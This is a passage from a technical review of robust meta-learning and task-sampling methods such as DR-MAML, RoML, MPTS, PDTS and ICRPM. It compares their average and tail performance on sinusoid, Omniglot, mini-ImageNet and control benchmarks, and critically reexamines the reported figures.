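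| Loss | Ordinary MAML | TR-MAML after 1 step | TR-MAML after 5 steps | DR-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.33 |

DR-MAML discards two tasks immediately, but it treats the task with a loss of 0.5 the same as the one with a loss of 3. TR-MAML discards tasks gradually until it trains on only one. In real training the losses change, and a task with weight 0 can regain weight because TR-MAML still samples it and measures its loss.

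TR-MAML builds up its task weights over many batches, so it needs a finite list of recurring tasks. DR-MAML doesn't need such a list, but it can only pick the hardest tasks from those sampled in each batch. If 5 of 100 tasks are hard and each batch is a random sample of 25 different tasks, about 23% of batches contain no hard tasks, and DR-MAML then trains on the hardest of the easy ones.

It also has to evaluate tasks that it then discards. If it keeps only the worst half, it must adapt to twice as many tasks to train on the same number per update. RoML and predictive task sampling instead try to choose hard tasks before evaluating them.

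### The experiments

In the sinusoid experiment, the learner sees 5 or 10 points on a sine wave and predicts the rest of the curve. Collins and colleagues divided the amplitudes, from 0.1 to 5, into 490 bands and treated each band as a task. They trained on 95 bands with amplitudes up to 1.05 and 5 bands just below 5, and tested on all 490. About 80% of the test tasks therefore had amplitudes that the learner had never seen.

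The image experiments use N-way K-shot problems, in which the learner sees K labelled images from each of N classes and then classifies new images. In Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, each task is an alphabet, and every class in a problem is a character from that alphabet. The Omniglot test uses 20 new alphabets, while the test on mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs, has only four tasks.

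In system identification, the learner sees 10 transitions of a physical system and predicts other transitions. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, tested this task on a pendulum with varying mass and length and on the Acrobot, a double pendulum with varying masses.

Each cell gives the average, the tail and the worst case on test tasks. The tail is the worst 30% for sinusoids and the worst 50% elsewhere. The first four rows show squared error, where lower is better, and the rest show percentage accuracy. A dash marks a missing value.

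| Experiment | Ordinary MAML | TR-MAML | DR-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoids, 5 points | 1.02 / – / 3.89 | 1.09 / 1.79 / 2.82 | 0.89 / 1.76 / 2.91 |
| Sinusoids, 10 points | 0.66 / – / 2.57 | 0.77 / 1.27 / 1.68 | 0.54 / 0.96 / 1.70 |
| Acrobot | 0.244 / 0.336 / – | 0.233 / 0.320 / – | 0.222 / 0.303 / – |
| Pendulum | 0.648 / 0.799 / – | 0.694 / 0.780 / – | 0.634 / 0.744 / – |
| Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | 93.5 / 91.6 / 82.5 | 93.1 / 91.3 / 85.3 | 93.7 / 92.1 / 84.1 |
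| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 67.6 / 60.4 / 49.7 | 74.3 / 68.5 / 58.4 | 74.6 / 66.4 / 51.0 |
| mini-ImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | 46.6 / 44.6 / 44.7 | 48.5 / 46.6 / 45.9 | 49.4 / 47.5 / 47.1 |

DR-MAML had a better average than ordinary MAML in every row, although the 0.2-point difference on 5-way Omniglot is within the variation between runs. It also improved every comparable tail and worst-case figure in the table. TR-MAML improved the worst case wherever it was measured, but its average was worse in four of the seven rows.

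Some of these differences are small. Wang and colleagues list TR-MAML's worst case on 5-point sinusoids as 2.28, apparently swapping two digits of the original 2.82. With 2.82, TR-MAML leads DR-MAML by only 0.09, well within the reported uncertainty. On mini-ImageNet, ordinary MAML's tail accuracy, 44.6%, is slightly below its worst-task accuracy, which is impossible if both figures come from the same results, so differences of a tenth of a point there mean little.

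### Does min-max training sacrifice too much?

*Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Collins and colleagues as evidence that the min-max principle "inevitably sacrifices too much average performance". The figures from those experiments only partly support this claim.

In sinusoid regression with 5 data points per task, TR-MAML's average error was 7% higher than ordinary MAML's, and its worst-case error was 28% lower. With 10 data points, its average error was 17% higher and its worst-case error was 35% lower. The 95% confidence intervals for the two methods' average errors overlap in both settings.

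On Omniglot, the effect on average performance depends on which average we use. Ordinary MAML draws alphabets in proportion to the number of problems they can generate, which favours large alphabets. An alphabet of 40 characters yields 42 times as many 5-way problems as one of 20 characters, and about 138 billion times as many 20-way problems. So at 20-way, ordinary MAML almost never trains on the small alphabets.

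Collins and colleagues found that whether TR-MAML lowers average accuracy while improving the worst case depends on how the average weights the training alphabets. On 20-way 1-shot problems, accuracy on the worst alphabet rises from 33.9% with ordinary MAML to 82.4% with TR-MAML. Average accuracy falls from 99.2% to 92.2% when each alphabet counts by its share of the problems, but rises from 76.5% to 90.0% when all alphabets count equally.

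In all five Omniglot settings that Collins and colleagues tested, TR-MAML had a lower problem-weighted training average than ordinary MAML, as expected, because only ordinary MAML optimises that average. On new alphabets, which are weighted equally, TR-MAML's mean was lower in two settings (by 0.4 and 2.3 points) and higher in three (by 1.7, 6.7 and 7.6 points).

Unlike ordinary MAML, TR-MAML also samples alphabets equally. The comparison doesn't include ordinary MAML with equal sampling, so equal sampling alone might have produced much of the gain.

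Later experiments further support the criticism. TR-MAML's average error on the pendulum was 7% above ordinary MAML's. In the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues also applied the min-max objective to conditional neural processes, which encode the examples as a vector instead of taking gradient steps. On sinusoids, average error rose from 0.023 to 0.048, and error on the worst half of tasks from 0.041 to 0.076. Any benefit in that experiment went to less than half of the tasks.

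Imperfect optimisation may be part of the problem. On the mini-ImageNet training tasks, TR-MAML's worst-task accuracy was 60.7% and DR-MAML's was 63.4%. An exact min-max solution would have the lowest possible worst-task loss on those tasks, so TR-MAML probably didn't reach it, although a method with lower worst-task accuracy can still have lower worst-task loss. For convex losses, Collins and colleagues show that reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many gradient evaluations. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, they guarantee only a point where the gradient is small, and a tenfold improvement can take 100,000 times as many evaluations.

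DR-MAML is less demanding because it averages over several tasks. On 5-point sinusoids, Wang and colleagues varied the share of tasks it keeps. When it kept at least the worst 20%, its average error was mostly lower than that of both other methods. With smaller shares, its average and tail errors approached TR-MAML's.

### Better thresholds and convergence analysis

Lv and colleagues changed how DR-MAML estimates its threshold. The original method takes the threshold directly from the sorted losses in the batch. Their version, DR-MAML+, uses kernel density estimation, which replaces each loss with a smooth bump and adds the bumps together into a curve. It then takes the threshold from that curve. On a trained sinusoid learner, these thresholds were closer to the true ones than the original method's, and the advantage grew with batch size.

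A better threshold improves training only if it changes which tasks the algorithm keeps. In the five-task batch above, every threshold above 0.3 and up to 0.5 keeps the same three tasks. This helps explain why DR-MAML+ gained so little on mini-ImageNet, where batches were small. Its test average rose from 49.4% to 49.9%, its tail from 47.5% to 48.1%, and its worst case from 47.1% to 47.2%. Smoothing also can't add a hard task that is missing from the batch.

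Lv and colleagues also analysed the algorithm as a game in which one player selects the worst tasks and the other then updates the learner. Near a solution, each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most

(factor for gradient descent on fixed tasks) + (learning rate × sensitivity of the task selection to the learner).

The sum must be below 1. If gradient descent alone gives 0.95 and the changing selection adds 0.03, halving the distance takes about 34 rounds instead of 14. The result assumes the selection changes smoothly with the learner, but in a finite batch, a task enters or leaves the selection abruptly when its loss crosses the threshold.

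Their bound on the tail loss for new tasks is less useful. One of its terms is α/(1 − α) times the largest possible loss, where α is the share of tasks left out, and this term doesn't shrink as the batch grows. When the method keeps only the worst half of tasks or less, as in all of their reported experiments, the term is at least the largest possible loss, so the bound rules out no possible loss.

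### An adversary that generates tasks

Filtering a batch can only select from tasks drawn from the designer's distribution. Wang and colleagues (2025) instead train an adversary to change the distribution itself. Their method, AR-MAML, represents each task by a few numbers, such as a pendulum's mass and length. The adversary is a normalising flow, a neural network that transforms samples from the initial distribution p₀ through reversible steps, so the probability of each new task is easy to calculate.

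The learner first updates w to lower its loss on the generated tasks. The adversary then makes tasks with above-average loss more likely. A penalty discourages it from moving far from p₀, so that it maximises

E over generated tasks of [loss] + λ E over p₀ of [log p_φ(task)],

where p_φ is the adversary's distribution. The second term falls without limit as the probability of a task that is common under p₀ approaches 0, so the adversary can't drop any such task completely. DR-MAML gives its discarded tasks no weight at all.

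Suppose half the tasks have a loss of 1 and half have a loss of 0.5. The adversary gives the harder half a probability of 84% with λ = 0.2, 91% with λ = 0.1, and 100% with λ = 0, which removes the penalty on shifting the task distribution. Wang and colleagues tried these three values on sinusoids. Without the penalty, the adversary's distribution collapsed onto a few regions of the task space, and the learner did badly on the initial distribution. Limiting the shift was therefore necessary for good average performance.

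With the penalty, AR-MAML had lower average and tail errors than ordinary MAML on the initial distribution in all six settings (sinusoids, the Acrobot and the pendulum, each with a uniform and a normal initial distribution). It reduced average error by about 2% to 10%.

AR-MAML's largest advantage over ordinary MAML came on the adversary's distribution, where its average sinusoid error was 0.405, compared with 0.508 for MAML. But AR-MAML had trained against this adversary, so the test favoured it. Its error was also lower there than on the initial uniform distribution, where it was 0.459. The adversary would have caused more error and incurred less penalty by leaving the distribution unchanged, so training had apparently not reached an equilibrium.

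### Training on the tail in system identification

Rufolo, Piga and Forgione (2025), in *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification*, applied batch filtering to a learner that adapts without gradient steps. The learner is a Transformer, the network type behind language models. It takes a sequence of inputs and outputs from an unknown system and predicts a mean and standard deviation for each of the system's outputs for new inputs. Each training step samples a batch of synthetic systems, ranks them by prediction loss and updates the network on the fraction with the highest loss. The paper reports better robustness both on systems like those in training and on different ones.

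The convergence proof, which builds on that of Wang and colleagues (2023), requires the estimated threshold to be accurate at every update. The allowed error is η/(βb²), where η is the learning rate and β limits how quickly the proportion of systems below a given loss can change. For the worst half of systems (b = 0.5), with η = 0.001 and β = 1, the error can be at most 0.004. Rufolo and colleagues call this their most restrictive assumption but consider it reasonable. A random batch can't guarantee such accuracy at every update.

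Their loss also makes some systems look hard when there is nothing left to learn. It is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the network assigns to the true output, so it includes the system's own noise. Suppose one system has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the network predicts its output distribution perfectly. The expected loss is still 1.42. If another system has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and only the network's mean is wrong, by 0.1, the expected loss is −0.38. A filter would keep the first system and discard the second, even though the network can improve only on the second. A regret objective, as in PAIRED, would avoid this by subtracting the best achievable loss.

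### Why did the average improve?

Wang and colleagues attribute DR-MAML's better averages to its robustness when test tasks differ from training tasks. That explanation is plausible for the sinusoid experiment in the main table. A learner that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of half the squared amplitude, which is 12.5 at amplitude 5 and 0.5 at amplitude 1. If a trained learner's errors scale the same way, the upper half of the amplitude range accounts for about 87% of the test average. Ordinary MAML trained mostly on small amplitudes, so giving more weight to large ones helped on the tasks that contribute most to the test average.

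A change in distribution can't explain every case. The 2025 paper also ran the sinusoid, Acrobot and pendulum tests on the initial distribution, which ordinary MAML optimises for. DR-MAML still had lower average and tail errors in all six settings, so ordinary MAML must not have found the best starting point for its own objective.

The published figures also give a rough check of whether training on hard tasks helps with easy ones. When the tail is the worst half of tasks, the mean over the easier half is twice the overall mean minus the tail mean. The table gives this easier-half mean for ordinary MAML and DR-MAML. The sinusoid, Acrobot and pendulum rows use a uniform initial distribution.

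| Test | Harder half, MAML → DR-MAML | Easier half, MAML → DR-MAML |
|---|---|---|
| Sinusoids (error) | 0.858 → 0.793 | 0.140 → 0.165 |
| Acrobot (error) | 0.336 → 0.303 | 0.152 → 0.141 |
| Pendulum (error) | 0.799 → 0.744 | 0.497 → 0.524 |
| mini-ImageNet, training tasks (accuracy) | 63.2 → 67.2 | 77.0 → 73.2 |
| mini-ImageNet, test tasks (accuracy) | 44.6 → 47.5 | 48.6 → 51.3 |
| Omniglot 20-way, test tasks (accuracy) | 60.4 → 66.4 | 74.8 → 82.8 |

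On sinusoids and the pendulum, the easier half got worse, and the average improved only because the harder half gained more. Average and tail performance can therefore both improve while performance on easy tasks declines. On the Acrobot, both halves improved, as would be expected if learning transferred from hard tasks to easy ones. On mini-ImageNet, the easier half lost 3.8 points among the training tasks but gained 2.7 among the test tasks. This looks more like regularisation, in which a learner fits its easy training tasks less closely and does better on new ones.

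Noise could account for the smallest gains. The pendulum average improved by 0.014, less than the standard deviation of 0.02 between runs of ordinary MAML. The average gains on sinusoids and the Acrobot in the same paper are about twice the standard deviation between runs. Results are less clear on a navigation task for a simulated point robot, where Lv and colleagues found that DR-MAML raised the average return from −21.1 to −19.6, but the worst half rose only from −29.2 to −28.9, with standard deviations above 1.

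DR-MAML also evaluates more tasks than ordinary MAML, which might help by itself. Wang and colleagues' results with Group DRO suggest that this is not the main cause of the improvement on mini-ImageNet. Group DRO needs no extra tasks because it keeps every task in the batch and gives those with higher losses exponentially more weight. Its average test accuracy was 49.1%, against 46.6% for ordinary MAML and 49.4% for DR-MAML. On 10-point sinusoids, however, Group DRO reduced average error only from 0.66 to 0.61, while DR-MAML reduced it to 0.54. Giving ordinary MAML as many task evaluations as DR-MAML would show how much of that remaining difference comes from the extra tasks.

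## Can choosing training tasks by difficulty improve both the average and the tail?

Filtering a batch for its hardest tasks, as DR-MAML does, requires many extra episodes in reinforcement learning, because measuring a policy's performance on a task means running episodes in it. To train on 20 tasks from the worst 10%, a filtering method has to run about 200 tasks and discard the results of 180. Several newer methods are designed to choose hard tasks before running any episodes, so that all the episodes are used for training.

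### Tails of tasks and tails of episodes

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg et al.) shows that policy gradients are easier to keep unbiased when the tail consists of tasks rather than episodes. With a tail of episodes, as in GCVaR, the update has to compare each return R with the threshold q where the tail begins. Any other reference value biases the gradient, sometimes so much that it points the wrong way. This is a serious restriction because most modern methods reduce noise by comparing returns with a critic's estimates.

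For a tail of tasks, the gradient is

mean over the worst share b of tasks of E[ (R − c) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ) ],

where hₜ is the agent's history in the task and c can be any reference value that doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. The difference arises because a change of policy alters the probability of each episode but not the probability of each task. Within a task, the probabilities of all possible returns always sum to 1, so subtracting the same c from every return leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Tasks do enter and leave the tail as the policy improves. But if expected returns vary continuously across tasks, a task that crosses the boundary has the same expected return as the one it replaces, so the swap has no first-order effect.

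Suppose the policy earns a return of either 2 or 8 on a hard task. With c = 5, the update makes the actions that earned 8 more likely. A method that targets the tail of episodes, with a threshold of 10, would penalize the actions in both runs, but would penalize those that earned 8 less.

CVaR-ML, a simple filtering method, has an unbiased gradient in theory, but it failed to learn on any of the six sets of tasks that Greenberg and colleagues tested for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. When the robot's mass varied, the method's mean return was 113, compared with 1,558 for the ordinary training it was based on. They suggest that filtering left too few tasks in each batch. Another possible cause is that the theorem assumes each task's expected return is known, whereas in the experiments the method estimated it from a single run of two episodes. A task could then enter the tail through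 bad luck in that run, which would bring back part of the problem with tails of episodes.

### Sampling hard tasks more often

RoML (Robust Meta RL), the main method in the paper, changes which tasks the simulator draws. If a method could draw only from the worst fraction b of tasks, it would get the same gradient on average, with at most b times the variance. For the worst 5%, this would reduce the variance at least 20-fold. RoML has to learn which tasks these are, and they change as the policy improves.

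The designer first describes each task by a few numbers and chooses an adjustable family of distributions over those numbers. For example, HalfCheetah's mass ranged from half to double its reference value, and a single parameter φ shifted the sampling distribution within that range. At φ = 0.5, all masses were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, and at φ = 0.8, the average draw was 80% of the way from the lightest mass to the heaviest.

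RoML trains the policy on every task it draws, then uses the 20% of tasks with the lowest returns to adjust φ so that similar tasks become more likely. When adjusting φ, it corrects for earlier oversampling with the same kind of weights as CeSoR. Two ideal rounds would narrow the focus to the worst 4% of tasks (20% of 20%). To avoid narrowing the focus too much, RoML estimates the return that marks the worst 5% of the original distribution. If more than 20% of the sampled tasks fall below that mark, it uses all the tasks below it to adjust φ. In the control experiments, RoML, like CeSoR, drew 20% of each batch from the original distribution.

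A cruder sampler, which selected the five worst of the first 100 tasks and trained only on those from then on, did much worse than RoML. On three of four HalfCheetah problems, its mean return on the worst 5% of tasks was lower than that of ordinary training, whereas RoML's was higher on all four.

Greenberg and colleagues also built a navigation problem with a short path over an exposed bridge and a longer, safer one. The tasks differ in how hard it rains, and rain makes the bridge slippery. Agents trained with ordinary meta-training learned to take the bridge and rarely fell, while those trained with RoML took the long path. RoML had a better mean over the worst 1% of tasks and a competitive overall mean. Once the agent stopped using the bridge, rain no longer affected its return, and the sampler gradually returned to the original distribution of rain.

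### What happened to the mean

Greenberg and colleagues added RoML to two standard meta-reinforcement-learning methods, VariBAD and PEARL, without retuning either. They tested VariBAD on 12 control problems and PEARL on six of them, with 30 seeds and 1,000 test tasks for each. RoML had a higher mean return than the method it modified on the worst 5% of tasks in all 18 experiments. Its mean return over all tasks was higher in five experiments and lower in 13.

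The table shows three HalfCheetah problems on which both methods ran. The tasks differ in target speed, mass, or several body properties. Each cell gives the return without RoML, then with it.

| Tasks differ in | Base method | Overall mean | Mean of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | VariBAD | −82 → −95 | −202 → −184 |
| Speed | PEARL | −534 → −519 | −1,156 → −1,089 |
| Mass | VariBAD | 1,558 → 1,581 | 1,072 → 1,259 |
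| Mass | PEARL | 1,726 → 1,553 | 1,115 → 1,186 |
| Body | VariBAD | 1,616 → 1,582 | 835 → 935 |
| Body | PEARL | 1,655 → 1,437 | 800 → 808 |

When mass varied, RoML improved both mean and tail return with VariBAD, but with PEARL it improved the tail and lowered the mean. When speed varied, the results for the two methods were reversed. Both methods faced the same tasks, so a conflict between tasks can't fully explain the trade-off. On the mass problem, RoML with PEARL also did worse on both measures than RoML with VariBAD, so part of PEARL's 173-point loss in mean return did nothing to improve the tail.

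The clearest poor trade-off was on the body problem, where PEARL lost 218 points of mean return and gained only 8 in the tail. All five gains in mean return were below 3%. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that training on hard tasks can be a useful curriculum, or that improvements on hard tasks can outweigh small losses on easy ones.

Some losses may come from behaviour that suits only the hard tasks. On a walking humanoid whose mass varied, RoML learned to lean forward, which let gravity help move a heavy body. Its mean on the worst 5% of tasks rose from 1,283 to 1,378, while its overall mean fell from 1,645 to 1,580. In principle, a meta-policy could wait to lean forward until its experience suggested a heavy body, so a better learner might avoid some of this loss.

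Greenberg and colleagues designed some problems to show a trade-off, for example by widening HalfCheetah's range of target speeds. Five out of 18 is therefore not an estimate of how often hard-task sampling raises the average in general. In a separate test on sine waves, they let the frequency vary because waves that differed only in amplitude and phase were too simple to produce a trade-off. The lack of a trade-off on these simpler waves fits the earlier sinusoid results, where DR-MAML improved both the average and the tail.

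### Predicting difficulty before running a task

RoML's simple family of distributions can be too restrictive, because a distribution with a single peak cannot concentrate on both very light and very heavy robots if both are hard to control. Model predictive task sampling (MPTS), which first appeared in 2025, scores individual tasks instead. In *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict a task's loss from its description, such as the robot's mass and target speed.

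The network learns from pairs of task descriptions and losses that training produces anyway. It summarises the recent pairs in a few random variables, z, whose spread reflects its uncertainty. By drawing z several times and predicting each candidate's loss each time, MPTS obtains a mean prediction m and a standard deviation s for every task. It then scores each task by

γ₀m + γ₁s,

and trains on the B tasks with the highest scores. With equal weights of 1, a task with a predicted loss of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 scores 8, so it ranks above a task with a predicted loss of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Trying the uncertain task improves the network's later predictions.

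MPTS approximates training on the worst half of a pool of 40 tasks by choosing 20, and it runs only those 20. However, errors in its difficulty predictions bias the training gradient, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The method also depends on hard tasks remaining hard after an update, which their theory supports when the learning rate is small and losses change smoothly.

### When the selected tasks are almost identical

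Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Robust*, found that a larger pool of candidate tasks could ruin training, even though predicting the loss of each extra task takes almost no computation. On Walker2dVel, where a two-legged robot has to match a target speed, MPTS's performance collapsed when the pool was eight times the size of the training batch. The tasks MPTS had sampled covered only a narrow range of speeds.

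Suppose target speeds range from 0 to 2 metres per second, and faster is always harder. The hardest 20 tasks in a random pool of 160 would typically lie above about 1.75, and the hardest 20 in a pool of 1,280 above about 1.97. The robot would then be training at nearly the same speed in almost every task in the batch. Qu and colleagues prove that if losses have a single peak and vary continuously, the chance that every selected task has a loss close to the peak approaches 1 as the pool grows. If 5% of all tasks are that close, the chance that all 20 selected tasks are among that 5% is below 0.1% for a pool of 160 and above 99.99% for a pool of 1,280.

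Training could in principle recover, because slow walking might become the hardest task once the robot had mastered fast walking, and the sampler would then select it. But the predictor receives new losses only for the tasks the sampler selects, so it gets no direct evidence if the robot becomes worse at slow walking while training on fast walking. The uncertainty term should eventually send the sampler back to slow speeds, but only if the predictor's uncertainty about those speeds rises as its old data become unreliable.

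MPTS avoided the most severe form of this problem by staying close to ordinary sampling. In the meta-reinforcement-learning experiments, it chose 20 tasks from a pool of 30, which approximates training on the hardest two thirds of tasks, and mixed in random tasks. Qu and colleagues report that the random tasks reduced the collapse but that performance still fell as the pool grew.

### Adding variety to the batch

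The paper's own method, PDTS (Posterior and Diversity Synergized Task Sampling), makes two changes. The first is posterior sampling, which draws z once per batch and ranks all the tasks by the resulting predictions. A task with an uncertain loss will rank high in some batches and low in others, so the method still explores. Posterior sampling also removes the need for the weights γ₀ and γ₁, and it makes one prediction per task instead of several.

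The second change is to score the whole batch together. PDTS looks for the batch that maximises

Σ predicted loss + λ × diversity,

where diversity can be, for example, the sum of squared distances between the descriptions of the selected tasks. Suppose it has to choose two of these three:

| Target speed | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 10 |
| 1.9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 7 |

Ranking by loss alone selects 2.0 and 1.9. With λ = 2, that pair scores 19 + 2 × 0.1² = 19.02, while the pair 2.0 and 0.5 scores 17 + 2 × 1.5² = 21.5, so PDTS selects the second pair. Finding the best batch exactly is NP-hard, but fast approximate methods exist.

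This measure of diversity does not guarantee even coverage. On a single scale, such as speed, the sum of squared distances is largest when half the tasks are at each end of the range. A large λ would therefore favour extreme tasks whether or not they were hard.

With these changes, Qu and colleagues could choose each batch of 20 training tasks from 1,280 candidates, a pool 64 times the size of the batch. With perfect predictions and no diversity term, they would train on the worst 1/64 of tasks, or about 1.6%. Prediction errors and the diversity term make the real objective less extreme, and they call it "nearly worst-case".

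### Higher averages and faster learning

Qu and colleagues compared the methods over seven random seeds, using the same number of training tasks per update. On four meta-reinforcement-learning problems, PDTS had an average return comparable to that of ordinary training (ERM). Its return on the worst 10% of tasks was more than 15% higher than every other method's on all of these problems except a HalfCheetah one where both mass and target speed varied. The filtering method, which ran twice as many tasks and discarded the easier half, lost more average return and struggled to improve the tail.

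PDTS also helped with domain randomisation, where the policy gets no practice episodes in a new environment. On three problems, its return on the worst 10% of environments was at least 8% higher than ordinary training's. The largest gain, 73%, was on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft whose engine strength varies. PDTS reached ordinary training's best average return 2.4 times faster on Pusher, where a robot arm pushes a puck, and 1.3 times faster on LunarLander.

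A method that speeds up training may not raise the final average. Suppose ordinary training takes 1,000 updates to reach an average return of 100 and then stops improving. A method that is 2.4 times faster reaches 100 in about 417 updates. If it also stops improving there, its average will be higher than that of ordinary training after 417 updates but the same after 1,000, although its tail could still be better.

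Most of PDTS's reported benefits for the average are in learning speed, which shows only that ordinary training took longer to reach its own best. A higher final average would show that ordinary training had settled on a policy below the best attainable average, and there are some signs of higher final performance. On LunarLander, PDTS had the highest returns across the engine strengths tested, including some outside the training range. On a task where a four-legged robot walks to a goal, ordinary training finished with the worst performance of all the methods.

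Percentage gains can be misleading here because many of these returns are close to zero or negative. A tail return that rises from 10 to 20 has doubled, but if every episode also included a fixed bonus of 100, the same improvement would be from 110 to 120, or 9%, even though the bonus would not change which policy was better. Gains in points, compared with the variation between runs, are easier to interpret.

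### Difficulty rankings that go out of date

Predictions can also fail because they describe the policy before its latest update. Suppose tasks X and Y have losses of 10 and 9. Training on X lowers its loss to 8, while Y stays at 9. A predictor fitted to the old losses still ranks X as harder, although Y now has the higher loss.

Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, analysed this delay in October 2026. They bound the average error in an ordinary predictor's estimate of the next losses by

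(error in estimating the current losses) + LηG,

where η is the learning rate, G limits the size of the policy's gradients and L limits how quickly losses change with the policy's parameters. More data can reduce the first term but not the second.

Their predictor, ICRPM, is a Transformer that takes the latest batch of tasks and losses as input and predicts the losses after the next policy update. It can therefore learn patterns such as a fall in loss on tasks similar to those just used for training. It learns from consecutive pairs of past batches, so it needs no extra episodes. In the experiments, it used the three most recent pairs and gave older ones less weight.

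For this predictor, Wen and colleagues give a bound of

ε + ½βη²G²,

where β limits the curvature of the losses and ε is the error in predicting their first-order change. If L, G and β are all 1 and η is 0.1, the delay term falls from 0.1 to 0.005. But the bound is lower overall only if ε is small enough, and the analysis assumes that the predictor captures the change instead of proving that it does.

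The table gives mean returns on the worst 10% of tasks over ten runs, with the standard error in brackets.

| Problem | Ordinary training | Filtering | MPTS | ICRPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed varies | −209.9 (7.6) | −195.5 (8.4) | −184.0 (8.3) | −180.2 (6.4) |
| Walker, speed varies | −34.2 (20.7) | −26.0 (14.7) | −27.9 (19.1) | −1.5 (7.2) |
| Reacher, goal varies | −31.1 (5.4) | −26.5 (5.6) | −33.2 (8.0) | −27.8 (3.8) |
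| LunarLander | 185.5 (30.4) | 96.8 (36.6) | 251.8 (4.1) | 265.8 (2.1) |
| ErgoReacher | 70.1 (1.4) | 72.9 (1.0) | 75.7 (1.1) | 78.3 (0.7) |

ICRPM had the best tail return on four of the five problems. Its advantage over MPTS is clearest on LunarLander and on ErgoReacher, a robot arm whose joints vary. Its 26.4-point lead over MPTS on Walker is large, but it is weaker evidence because MPTS's results varied so much between runs. On Reacher, simple filtering did slightly better than ICRPM, and MPTS did slightly worse than ordinary training.

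Much of the gain on LunarLander may be in reliability. Ordinary training's tail return had a standard error of 30.4 over ten runs, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 100 points between runs, compared with about 7 for ICRPM. A few failed runs can therefore change the apparent size of an improvement. PDTS's lead over ordinary training was smaller in the newer experiments, where ICRPM beat PDTS with a tail return 43% above ordinary training's, than in the earlier paper, where PDTS was 73% above ordinary training.

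Wen and colleagues describe ICRPM's average returns on these control problems as competitive, so the tail improved without a clear loss of average performance. On sine waves, ICRPM had lower average error and lower tail error than every other method tested, including ordinary training.

Two further tests on LunarLander suggest that the gain comes from looking ahead. A version of ICRPM with a simpler network still outperformed MPTS, and MPTS still did worse than ICRPM when given the same recent history. ICRPM needed little extra computing time. On Walker, it took 8% longer than ordinary training, compared with 7% for MPTS and 34% for filtering.

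### Choosing prompts of medium difficulty

The same predictors can choose prompts for training language models, but in these experiments the aim was to find prompts of intermediate difficulty, not the hardest ones. Wen and colleagues chose prompts with a predicted success rate close to 50% to train Qwen3-4B-Base on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

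The reason is the training method, group relative policy optimisation, which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from. With eight independent answers, this happens less than 1% of the time when the success rate is 50%, but about 66% of the time when it is 95%. A prompt that the model never solves gives no useful signal, so selecting the worst prompts could stop learning.

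The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved after training. PCL, GRESO and MoPPS are earlier methods that also try to avoid uninformative prompts.

| Prompt selection | Harder test set | Mixed test set | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.1 | 73.8 | 62.5 |
| PCL | 51.0 | 72.8 | 61.9 |
| MoPPS | 52.9 | 73.9 | 63.4 |
| GRESO | 53.8 | 73.8 | 63.8 |
| ICRPM | 55.7 | 75.1 | 65.4 |

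ICRPM also reached high accuracy sooner. But PCL, which also predicts difficulty, did slightly worse than random selection, so predicting difficulty does not guarantee an improvement. ICRPM's gain over random selection was larger on the harder test set (4.6 points versus 1.3), but each figure is an average over all the puzzles in the set. None of these results measures performance on the worst share of prompts.

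### What these methods need

RoML and the three predictive methods all need some control over which tasks the learner practises, as well as useful descriptions of those tasks. A simulator provides exact masses and target speeds, but a company may not know why some customers are hard to serve. If the task descriptions omit a sensor fault that makes some robots fail, the predictor cannot distinguish those robots from the others and so cannot select them for more training.

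Tasks with similar descriptions must also have similar losses. This can fail near a threshold, for example if a robot walks well up to a certain mass and falls just above it. It can also fail when tasks have no natural order, as in Greenberg and colleagues' example of image classification, where each task is a set of classes and there is no obvious distance between two sets. MPTS can use numerical descriptions from a text encoder, but these help only if they capture what makes a task difficult.

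The control experiments all drew test tasks from simulators, mostly over the same ranges as in training. They therefore show better performance on rare or difficult conditions that the designer had already included, but not that the methods would find a danger missing from the simulator.

The evidence for the predictive methods also comes from overlapping teams. Qi Wang and Yun Qu co-wrote the papers on MPTS, PDTS and ICRPM, and Qi Wang also worked on DR-MAML. The later papers repeat comparisons with the earlier methods and report some results unfavourable to them, such as MPTS's collapse on Walker and its poor tail return on Reacher. But shared code and experimental choices could affect all three sets of results in the same way.

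Another team, Qu and colleagues, partially checked RoML by running it with PEARL on two HalfCheetah problems and reporting the mean return on the worst 5% of tasks.

| Tasks differ in | PEARL | PEARL with RoML | PEARL with MPTS | PEARL with PDTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 847 (42) | 855 (35) | 945 (26) | 993 (26) |
| Mass | 1,118 (51) | 1,197 (59) | 1,209 (45) | 1,296 (41) |

RoML's gains of 8 and 79 points are close to the 8 and 71 that Greenberg and colleagues found, but they are small compared with the uncertainty in the newer results. PDTS's gains of 146 and 178 points are larger and clearer. The comparison covers only tail returns, so it does not show whether PDTS avoided the large losses in mean return that RoML had with PEARL on these two problems.
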